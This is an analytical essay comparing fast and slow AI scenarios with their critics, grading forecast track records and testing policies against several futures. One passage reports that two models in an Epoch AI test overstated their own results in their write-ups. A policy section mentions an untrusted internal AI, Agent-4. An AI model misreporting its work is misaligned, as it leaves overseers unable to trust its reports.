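In his review on Second Thoughts, Steve Newman pointed out that the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the authors themselves scored at only 17 percent. He thought this was the most important number and that the overall score hid it. He argued that the other scores mostly measured things like tests and data centres.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 percent was misleading because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. As an invented example, suppose they first believed that AI was making research 20 percent faster in April 2025 and would make it 50 percent faster by December. Suppose they later decided that the April figure was really zero and the December figure was 25 percent. By their revised figures, the speed-up grew by 25 points, close to the predicted 30. But measured from the original starting point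 of 20, it grew by only 5 points out of 30, or 17 percent.

Newman corrected his review, but the scenario had still overestimated how useful AI was in early 2025. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it wrote the scenario before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an experiment on the subject. METR found that programmers working on open-source software took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

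By November 2026 METR had very different results. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at data on unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI.

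In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the scenario had looked worst on this measure. Less than three months before the update, the chance of this was less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They now all expect that in 2027 some company will have AI that can replace its human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

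Relying too heavily on this result would be a mistake. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Outsiders can't check that evidence, and even the people who saw it thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

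Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He compared the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time on real research work with the length given in *AI 2027*, which was 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks might have been impossible for anyone.

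Naam and METR could both be right. A researcher who hands an AI hundreds of 12-minute jobs may work much faster, even if the AI would botch a week-long job. *AI 2027* would then be right about how much AI speeds up research but wrong about how long it can work alone. That error would matter because the rest of the scenario depends on AIs that can run the research themselves.

One of Newman's readers made a related complaint, that *AI 2027* is two stories. Life goes on more or less normally until early 2027, and then AI suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first story right doesn't show that the second will happen. The authors' method partly assumes that it does, since they measure how fast events are unfolding compared with the scenario and then shift the remaining events earlier or later. Lifland expects some evidence about the second story to appear before AI can do everything,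 but he worries that it won't be obvious enough to change people's minds.

### Zitron's record

The most thorough check of Zitron's predictions is Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu had seen a Reddit post mocking them and wondered whether its author had picked the worst ones, so Luu asked ChatGPT to list predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the original posts. Luu removed predictions that nobody could prove wrong, that were true almost by definition, whose deadlines hadn't passed, or that ChatGPT had misread.

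Zitron's predictions held up badly. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. He implied that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, couldn't find a buyer even at $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025 and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Luu concedes that Meta could still be dying slowly, but Zitron had argued that big technology companies turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow.

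The Reddit post wrongly counted one of Zitron's predictions as a failure because OpenAI hadn't collapsed within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu also left this prediction out, judging it too close to certain to earn any credit.

The method has weaknesses, since an AI chose the candidates and Luu clearly can't stand Zitron's writing. Luu also expects the review to contain several errors and has already corrected one about which OpenAI model a prediction referred to. But when someone calls a company's target absurd and the company beats it by half, the prediction has failed regardless of how it was selected.

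Zitron's defence doesn't address particular predictions. He told *Vanity Fair* that he had learned a lot, and wrote in a Reddit comment, which Luu quotes, that his thoroughness frustrates people who don't do thorough work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found that Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue counted the first ten days of March twice and treated the two months from 21 August as one. Some of Zitron's fans say he is early rather than wrong. That could be true of his prediction of a crash, but not of his claims that models had stopped improving.

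Luu also noticed that Zitron began to make fewer predictions with dates after writing that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Zitron said he stood by his earlier prediction and thought it more useful to describe what the bubble's end would involve. Luu suspects that Zitron was tired of being wrong. Zitron's later claims are harder to check because fewer of them have dates.

### Marcus's claims, one by one

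Marcus's May 2025 essay contains few dates, but several of its claims about AI agents and research are clear enough to check. Epoch AI, a research group, provided one of the best tests in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

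| What Marcus claimed | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agents of mid-2025 would be unreliable, as in the scenario | Personal-assistant agents appeared, but few people used them | Right |
| Reliable agents that truly advance AI research were unlikely by the end of 2025 | Agents helped a lot with coding but less with other parts of research | Right |
| It would be astounding if agents contributed fundamentally new ideas to AI by the end of 2025 | Even in October 2026, models did poorly on Epoch AI's test | Almost certainly right |
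| Agents like the scenario's would probably remain demos for years | By September 2025 the coding agent Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year | Wrong about coding |
| Invented facts and silly errors would keep plaguing agents | Agents at OpenAI were reliable only on short tasks | Right, but they became useful anyway |
| Training on AI-generated data would help far less outside maths and coding | Much of METR's evidence of faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers | Fits the evidence so far |
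| General intelligence was further off than in the scenario, by years if not decades | The scenario's authors again expect AI researchers that can replace humans in 2027 | Open |

Marcus did well at predicting what wouldn't happen by the end of the year, but he was wrong about how long AI's problems would last. Early in 2025, saying that AI was unreliable and saying that it would stay unreliable for years sounded like the same opinion, but the two claims needed different evidence, and he had much more for the first.

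Marcus's worst miss was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made one of the few forecasts that anticipated AI's success with famous unsolved problems. Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar reward each, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Marcus should have taken Schmidt's forecast more seriously, since two months before dismissing it he had himself explained that AI was improving quickly at maths because a computer can check the answers.

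Others shared his view. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but gave it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

### What is still possible?

Among the scenarios in which AI disappoints, an early plateau has held up worst. In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau", progress slows noticeably by the end of 2026. But in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Progress could still slow in 2028, perhaps because the next generation of data centres proves too expensive, but a plateau scenario written now would have to start from much more capable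 AI.

Lunt's predictions are for the end of 2027, which is still a year away. He expected that AI would not substantially speed up software projects, and put the gain to his own programming at less than 25 percent. If METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, his prediction about software projects will probably turn out wrong. His prediction that language models will keep making mistakes a five-year-old wouldn't make may hold up better, since a model can prove theorems and still do something idiotic on a shopping website.

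An investment bust remains quite possible. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. That is about $4.2 billion a month, slightly more than the $4 billion minimum that Zitron had thought OpenAI would need to pay for its Texas data centre. But in the third quarter OpenAI reportedly had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Zitron underestimated demand, but he may yet be right that OpenAI's revenue won't cover its costs.

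Industry-wide revenue has exceeded even the fast scenario's figures. Todd found that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. This makes a sudden lack of customers less likely, and Ellen has already lost his bet on a crash in revenue. But investors paid for years of continued growth, so a company can disappoint them even while its sales are rising.

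The prediction that AI would spread slowly through the economy has held up best. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there hasn't been one. People used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected but still a small share. Newman told Kokotajlo and Lifland that AI companies' revenue was crazily high for such a young technology but crazily low for systems as capable as the test scores implied. Narayanan and Kapoor can explain both, because they always expected AI to do well on tests long before hospitals and law firms reorganised around it.

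*AI 2027* and the slow-diffusion view both predict very capable AI in a fairly ordinary economy in late 2026, so that outcome would not favor either. The slow-diffusion view would be harder to defend if AI systems replaced human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect.

### Who gets a mark?

The track records of scenarios and critiques are hard to compare, so it isn't clear that scenarios have done better. *AI 2027* contains hundreds of details, many of them numbers that should rise over time. If a number reaches its predicted value late, a grader can still give the prediction 70 percent. Marcus's claim that agents would remain demos for years can only be graded right or wrong, and a reader first has to decide how many years he meant.

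Predictions also vary in difficulty, and counting the correct ones rewards people for making easy ones. Most dramatic events don't happen by a given date, so a skeptic who predicts that they won't will usually be right. A scenario writer can also make easy predictions by describing things that are already happening.

Even a careful grader can get more than one score from the same verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known text that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The score is three out of eight, or three out of four without the undecided predictions. The scorecard does at least state in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

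Predictions would be easier to grade if they included probabilities. The Brier score, for example, squares the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave Gemini a 30 percent chance of reaching 500 million users would get a penalty of 0.49, and one who gave it a 1 percent chance would get 0.98. Zitron gave no probability. Luu thinks Zitron's wording implied the highest possible confidence, but a more lenient grader could treat it as exaggeration and halve the penalty. Luu also warns that a forecaster could hide serious failures in an average by adding many predictions that were almost certain to come true.

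Reviewers also choose whom to grade. Luu picked Zitron for being the most widely cited AI skeptic rather than the most careful, and recommended whitequark's arguments without grading them. Todd looked mainly at people who had given numbers, which leaves out most critiques. His finding that almost everyone underestimated AI is strong evidence about forecasters, including the superforecasters with the best records on world politics, but not about skeptics who never gave a figure. The *AI 2027* authors graded their own work fairly strictly, but they still decided which of their statements counted.

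The fairest comparison would come from asking everyone the same questions before the answers are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of this kind, run by the group AI Digest. Respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A single verdict of "hype" or "not hype" would have missed that these errors ran in opposite directions. AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026. Marcus or Zitron could fill it in without writing a scenario, and a grader could mark them on the same questions as Kokotajlo.

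## How does the imbalance affect what readers and planners see?

Most people who have come across an AI scenario have seen one in which AI keeps improving fast. There is good evidence that these scenarios reach more people than those in which AI disappoints, and fairly good evidence that one of them helped move share prices for a day. It is much harder to show that they have changed any policy.

### A podcast and a vice president

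*AI 2027* drew almost one million early visitors and soon attracted the mainstream press. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked Kokotajlo how fast the AI revolution was happening and whether AI would destroy humanity. The *New York Times* ran the interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

The story's most powerful known reader is Vice President Vance. In May 2025 he told Douthat, also in the *New York Times*, that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. His remark doesn't show that he believed the paper or that it affected any decision. Asked about its audience on its blog, the AI Futures Project said that its top priority was being correct, its second was explaining its ideas engagingly to a wide audience, and reaching specific powerful groups came "maybe third", although it does talk to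 people in government.

"Plateau", the Centre for Future Generations' story about disappointing progress, doesn't seem to have had anything like this attention. Narayanan and Kapoor did much better, with opinion pieces and magazine coverage, but Prospect described their essay as important "if much less hyped" than Kokotajlo's forecasts. Zitron also has a large audience. He, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly offer readers arguments, so the difference in reach between the two sides is much bigger for stories than for opinions.

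Nobody seems to have measured how reading *AI 2027* changes people's beliefs. The psychology experiments on imagined events suggest that it should make fast progress seem more likely, but the direct evidence is anecdotal. One hardware engineer, who didn't believe the scenario, complained on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo had told everyone there were one or two years left. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, saying the team had always spread its probabilities over several years. The engineer replied that the number 2027 had become Kokotajlo's "claim to fame" anyway. This suggests that the date in the title reached people who never saw the probabilities behind it.

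Critiques may also leave their readers unprepared. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued that the American left had convinced itself that AI was something to hate, mock and ignore, and left the debate about its future to the right. Kagan-Kans quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks the left will come to see this as "a generational mistake". Someone who has learned only that AI is overhyped has no particular reason to think about an investment bust or bad AI in hospitals, both of which would normally interest the left. But the essay is about a political movement's attitude, and it doesn't show that more scenarios would have changed that attitude.

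### Testing a policy by telling a story

The AI Futures Project thinks policymakers should use scenarios much more than they do. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal for governing AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether every company and government is already doing what best serves its interests. The team calls it a big red flag if the writer can't produce such a story, though a proposal that passes may still be a bad one.

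Writing a scenario changed the team's own plans. They were writing a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. They noticed that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities to match. A good critic might have found the same problem, but the team apparently found it only because they had to put the events in order.

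They also give examples of proposals that fail. Governments have often responded to automation by retraining workers. The team imagines AI that automates all knowledge work and asks where the retrained workers would go, since the same AI might soon learn manual jobs too. Another proposal would make AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. The team tests this in the world of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is using an AI called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster, isn't sure it can trust Agent-4, and has a Chinese rival two months behind. Legal liability would hardly affect what OpenBrain does next.

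Both proposals look better in a slower future. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the British Government Office for Science in June 2026, describes one called "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows after 2028 and only the most junior and routine jobs are at much risk. Displaced workers often take big pay cuts when they change careers, and a few new jobs appear in installing and auditing AI. A retraining programme would have people to help and jobs to train them for. Legal liability is one of the main reasons organisations in this scenario limit what their AI may do, so a liability law could do a lot of good or real damage, depending on how well it is written.

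The AI Futures Project has considered this objection and accepts that someone worried about a different danger could reasonably defend liability. The team says that becoming too attached to one story is perhaps the biggest risk of their method, and they want policies that would work in many plausible worlds. They suggest asking "what if timelines are longer", but their example is that China might have time to build its own supply of chips. They don't ask what would happen to a policy if investors stopped paying for AI.

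The question about everyone's interests also makes a bust easy to overlook. A bubble lasts because many investors keep shares that they would be better off selling, so an author who assumes every investor has good judgement will never write a crash. When a reader objected that President Trump doesn't behave like a rational actor, the team replied that the question was only a sanity check, and that a plan can rely on irrational behaviour if there is a good argument for expecting it. An author could therefore justify a crash, because there are many good arguments for expecting investors to behave irrationally.

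### One rule in two futures

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on a threshold of computing power. Suppose a government requires any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to pay for 90 days of testing by outside experts before releasing it.

An official who tests this rule against *AI 2027* soon finds that it misses the danger, which comes from OpenBrain using Agent-4 inside the company without releasing it. The official therefore changes the rule so that companies must test a model before using it themselves. But the rival is two months behind, so a company that waits 90 days will lose its lead. With research running at 50 times the normal speed, it would also give up about 12 years of ordinary research. The official concludes that the rule needs an agreement with China, or a much faster test for the first few uses. The exercise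 is useful, and the official might reasonably think the rule is now ready.

Suppose investors lose patience at the start of 2027, when the best model has used 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold. Nobody can afford to train a bigger one, but researchers still find more efficient methods, and each year the same results take only a third as much computing power. After a little over two years, a small company can match the best model of 2027 using under 10²⁶ operations, so it doesn't have to test anything. This matters less in the fast future, because the most dangerous models are always the newest and biggest, which the rule covers.

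Something similar happens in "Plateau", by the Centre for Future Generations, where developers shrink the best models until they run on phones. In one of its endings, a ban on open publication covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Plateau" doesn't explain how the ban treats a compressed model that falls below the limit, though compressing a model to get around the ban would be one of the first things a hacker tried.

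The bust causes two other problems that would never come up in *AI 2027*. If companies train fewer large models, the testers lose their fees and have to lay off staff. In "Slow Burn", investment cuts also hold back safety research. And if a developer goes bankrupt, the administrators will want to sell its most valuable asset, which may be the model's weights. The rule as written doesn't apply to the buyer, who didn't train the model.

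The government could fix all this cheaply in advance. It could base the rule partly on what a model can do, pay the testers out of general taxation, and attach the testing duty to the model's weights, so that whoever buys them takes it on. These changes wouldn't get in the way if progress turned out to be fast. An official who had read only *AI 2027*, or only critiques of it, would have had no reason to think of them.

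Conversely, an official who tested the rule only against "Slow Burn" would probably let companies use untested models internally, because in that scenario AI speeds up AI research but doesn't take it over.

### A memo from June 2028

The clearest case of a scenario affecting its readers comes from finance. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026), a memo written as if in June 2028. It describes what might happen if the optimists were right about AI and that turned out to be the problem. The memo reportedly had more than 20 million views on X, although a view can mean that someone scrolled past it.

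In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 has lost 38 percent since its peak of nearly 8,000 in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises how this happens. Companies replace office workers with AI agents, spend the savings on more AI, and then replace more workers. Well-paid professionals lose their jobs and stop paying their mortgages. Software companies default on their loans because their customers' agents can now write the same software. Output keeps growing, but the money goes to the owners of computing power and not to people who would spend it in shops. (deBoer's limits of 18 percent unemployment and a 60 percent fall in share prices would both survive this catastrophe.)

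OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the memo's preface, which describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction" whose sole purpose is to model a possibility that was "relatively underexplored".

The next day, the S&P 500 lost 1 percent and an investment fund of software companies lost 4.8 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell by more than 9 percent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

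The memo was only partly responsible for the fall in share prices. Investors were also worried about tariffs that day, and the most dramatic fall, IBM's 13 percent, came as Anthropic announced that its coding agent could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that mainly runs on IBM's computers. The best evidence that the memo mattered is that shares in companies it named fell sharply. The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone all lost at least 6 percent, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard at least 4 percent. Tariffs don't obviously explain why shares in a company that processes card payments should fall four times as much as the whole market. Still, this was one day's trading, and some investors may have sold because they expected others to take the memo seriously.

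The rebuttals came within days. Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures count against the start of the story, in which layoffs begin in early 2026, but we can infer little from them about 2028. Flight's better argument was that replacing most office workers would take vastly more computing power, which would push up its price. Companies would stop replacing workers once the AI cost more than the workers did.

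Flight also objected to the idea that spending could collapse while output grew. If AI makes production cheaper, prices should fall and profits should rise, and the owners will spend, invest or pay tax on those profits. The memo's crisis could therefore happen only if the owners did almost nothing with the money. Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky partly defended the memo by citing "Engels' pause", the decades around 1800 when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. Workers can therefore miss out on growth for a long time, but the British economy kept growing throughout, so the precedent isn't evidence that total spending would collapse.

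Citadel Securities responded to a scenario with a critique, as Marcus did to *AI 2027*. Flight expects AI to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as the market fills up. That is close to a forecast of slow diffusion, but investors would have had to work out for themselves what the curve implied for Visa in 2028.

The memo describes a crash that happens even though AI is as capable as its believers expected. Both of the most widely seen AI scenarios therefore have AI succeeding technically and people suffering as a result. But investors don't seem to need a scenario to worry that AI will disappoint. Bloomberg noted that fears about cheap Chinese competition and an AI bubble had already caused sell-offs in the previous year.

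### Which futures have a story?

AI capability can keep improving or stall, investment can hold up or collapse, and AI can spread through the economy quickly or slowly. That makes eight combinations. The table marks a combination as having a full story only if someone has described it as a sequence of events with dates or at least a rough chronology.

| Capability | Investment | Diffusion | Full story? | What exists |
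|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Holds | Fast | Yes | *AI 2027*; Citrini and Shah's memo |
| Continues | Holds | Slow | No | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay |
| Continues | Collapses | Fast | Partly | Yitz's timeline, which stops at the end of 2027 |
| Continues | Collapses | Slow | No | Comparisons with the dot-com crash |
| Stalls | Holds | Fast | Yes | The Vastum and OpenConnection stories |
| Stalls | Holds | Slow | No | Some of Lunt's predictions |
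| Stalls | Collapses | Fast | No | "Open Frontier", a description of 2030 by the Government Office for Science |
| Stalls | Collapses | Slow | Yes | "A bright winter", by the Centre for Future Generations; Zitron's arguments |

Some of these placements are debatable. In Citrini and Shah's memo the stock market crashes, but companies keep spending on AI, so it counts here as a future in which investment holds. "Open Frontier" has a market correction in 2028 and fairly wide adoption, but it describes the world in 2030 more than the events leading up to it. "Slow Burn" is similar, and belongs in the last row. The sixth row may be empty because it's hard to believe that investors would keep funding AI that neither improved nor spread.

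The most surprising gap is in the second row, which has no story even though its future looks most like late 2026. The fourth row has no story either. In it, investors eventually lose patience with the same slow diffusion, which is an obvious way for the second row's future to end.

None of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios describes a world in which AI is highly capable but adoption is low. The Office generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to more adoption, because better reliability creates more uses and more trust. In a list of limitations, it acknowledges that adoption could stay low despite high capability if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

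### The missing quadrant

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained of a similar gap, but in the debate as a whole. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people by whether they take seriously AI's potential to transform society and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks, such as laws, habits and slow organisations, that can delay or limit a capable AI's effects.

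People who believe in AI's potential but not the bottlenecks expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. This group includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing AI's improvement is the main way to keep society safe. The opposite group understands the bottlenecks well but uses them to protect existing professions and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, and say there is "a sparsity of thinking" in that group compared with the others.

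Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to explain what is missing. An optimist predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. A doubter replies that clinical trials are the bottleneck, because they take years no matter what drugs AI discovers. They think the doubter is right but should also ask whether trials could safely go faster, for example by simulating some of them on computers, and what regulators would have to change.

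Their complaint applies to many skeptical critiques, which also identify the obstacle and go no further. But Kapoor and colleagues don't count how many people work in each area, and they were announcing a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, to work in the area they call neglected. They acknowledge that other groups already work in it.

Their quadrant also covers only part of the table above. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so it leaves out a plateau. Neither of their questions concerns money, so someone who expects an investment bust could be in any of the four corners. The new lab could most easily supply the second row, perhaps with a story that follows one drug through a reformed system of trials from 2027 to 2035. Its founders say they plan to measure AI's benefits and harms, study disruption to jobs and propose ways to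 make society more resilient. That work would provide good material for such a story, whether or not they write it.

### Planning for a crash without a story

There is a good case that the imbalance matters less than it seems, because the people responsible for dealing with a bust already know that one could happen. *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’* (Rugaber, 2025) reported that the International Monetary Fund saw echoes of the dot-com boom in October 2025. In December the Bank of England warned that US share prices resembled those before the dot-com crash, and the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* brought the warning to a far bigger audience than most scenarios reach. Anyone who followed the news in those months would probably have come across the idea that AI shares might collapse.

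In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a sharp reassessment of AI profits could take roughly 0.4 percentage points off growth, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* reports. PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short* quotes the IMF's warning that lower expectations of AI's effect on productivity could reduce investment and set off an abrupt market correction. The warning briefly describes a future in which AI progress disappoints, and it comes from an institution that finance ministries listen to.

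By July 2026 the Bank of England had examined a hypothetical fall in AI shares and found that it could spread to Britain and reduce GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to MoneyAM. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI* that the Bank was also worried about AI companies borrowing heavily to invest and hedge funds borrowing to buy shares. Zitron had been describing the same kind of chain, from one company's debts to the next, since 2025.

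A financial authority may not need to include AI in its scenarios. In June 2026 the Bank of England published a test for more than 40 firms involved in private markets, in which share prices fall by 35 percent, inflation reaches 7 percent and the British economy shrinks by 4 percent. Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026) reports that unspecified geopolitical events cause these shocks. A lender that can survive a 35 percent fall in share prices after a war can probably survive most of the effects of the same fall after a disappointing AI model.

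Ordinary planning also covers slow diffusion by default. A ministry that forecasts next year's tax revenue or decides how many nurses to train normally assumes that the economy will work much as it does now. *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), a press release about the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, says that such assumptions were still prevalent among European policymakers. If so, a vivid story about fast AI may have led officials to consider something they would otherwise have ignored, while a story in which little changed would have added little to what they already assumed.

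This case is stronger for central banks than for anyone else. The Bank's estimate covers GDP and share prices. It doesn't help a hospital decide what to do if the company behind its diagnostic software goes bankrupt, nor does it help a town that has promised electricity and land to a half-built data centre. They need to know what would go wrong in what order and how much warning they would get, which an average effect on GDP doesn't show. Assuming continuity doesn't help them either, because a planner who expects AI to change little may still assume that the AI companies will keep paying their bills.

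Some evidence also suggests that fast AI competes for the attention of officials who model crashes. Less than two weeks after Citrini and Shah's memo, Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank was planning to simulate mass job losses from AI that works, and might add this shock to its tests of ordinary banks. The timing doesn't prove that the memo influenced the Bank, and Bloomberg mentions only warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Bank later studied a fall in AI shares as well, so in this case the more vivid fear of job losses didn't displace that scenario.
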